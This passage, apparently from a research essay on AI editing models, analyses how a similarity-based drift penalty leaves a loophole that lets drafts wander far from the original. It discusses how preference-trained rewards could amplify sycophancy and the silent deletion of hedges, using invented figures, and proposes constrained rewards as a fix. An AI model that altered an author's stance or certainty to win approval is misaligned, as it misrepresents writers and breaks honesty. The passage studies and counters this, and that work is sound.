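2 × max(0, 0.85 − cos(*P<sub>t</sub>*, *P*<sub>*t*+1</sub>))

where *P<sub>t</sub>* and *P*<sub>*t*+1</sub> are successive drafts and cos is the similarity of their embeddings. An edit with a similarity of 0.85 or more incurs no penalty. Geometrically, that allows the embedding to turn by up to 32 degrees in each edit. Three turns in the same direction could bring it past 90 degrees, where the first and last drafts have no similarity at all. Real edits are unlikely to go that far, but the reward does nothing to prevent it. Measuring from a fixed baseline would close this gap, though embeddings would still miss many small changes of meaning.

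### Does rewarding preference work against fidelity?

A model rewarded only for matching people's preferences would probably learn to keep editing even as the text drifts from the original. Ziegenbein and colleagues asked three people to compare versions of 100 arguments for overall quality. The raters ranked the version from the eleventh round of editing first for 82 percent of the arguments, although it had drifted much further from the original than the version from the first round.

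However, the raters hadn't written the arguments, and the originals were inappropriate, so some of the lost meaning may have been insults that nobody needed to preserve. Röttger and colleagues provide better evidence because they asked the writers themselves. The writers preferred the AI's version less often when it distorted their stance less, but those more faithful paragraphs were also less clear and confident, which may be why.

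Research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users, suggests how a preference for deleting hedges could grow during training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that training increases agreement when responses that agree with the user receive higher rewards on average. By analogy, the same should apply to deleting hedges, because the mechanism isn't specific to sycophancy. To use invented numbers, suppose a model deletes "probably" in 20 percent of its edits, and raters slightly prefer those edits because they are shorter. If training multiplies the odds of deletion by 2.7, the rate rises to about 40 percent, although nobody asked for greater certainty.

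Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward with a penalty for agreement. An editing model could have a similar penalty for unauthorised changes, or developers could use preferences only to choose among edits that preserve every protected commitment:

choose the *T* that maximises *u*(*T*), subject to *c*(*T*) = *c*(*B*) for every protected *c*

Here *u* is how much people like the edited text. The model could still learn to write clearer sentences, but it couldn't earn a higher reward by making the resident sound surer about the bus lane. Users might like the result less at first, as they did in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues. Developers could partly make up for this by offering the bolder sentence separately, with a note saying what it changes. If the author chose it, the specification would record a change of intent and the model could be rewarded for the suggestion.
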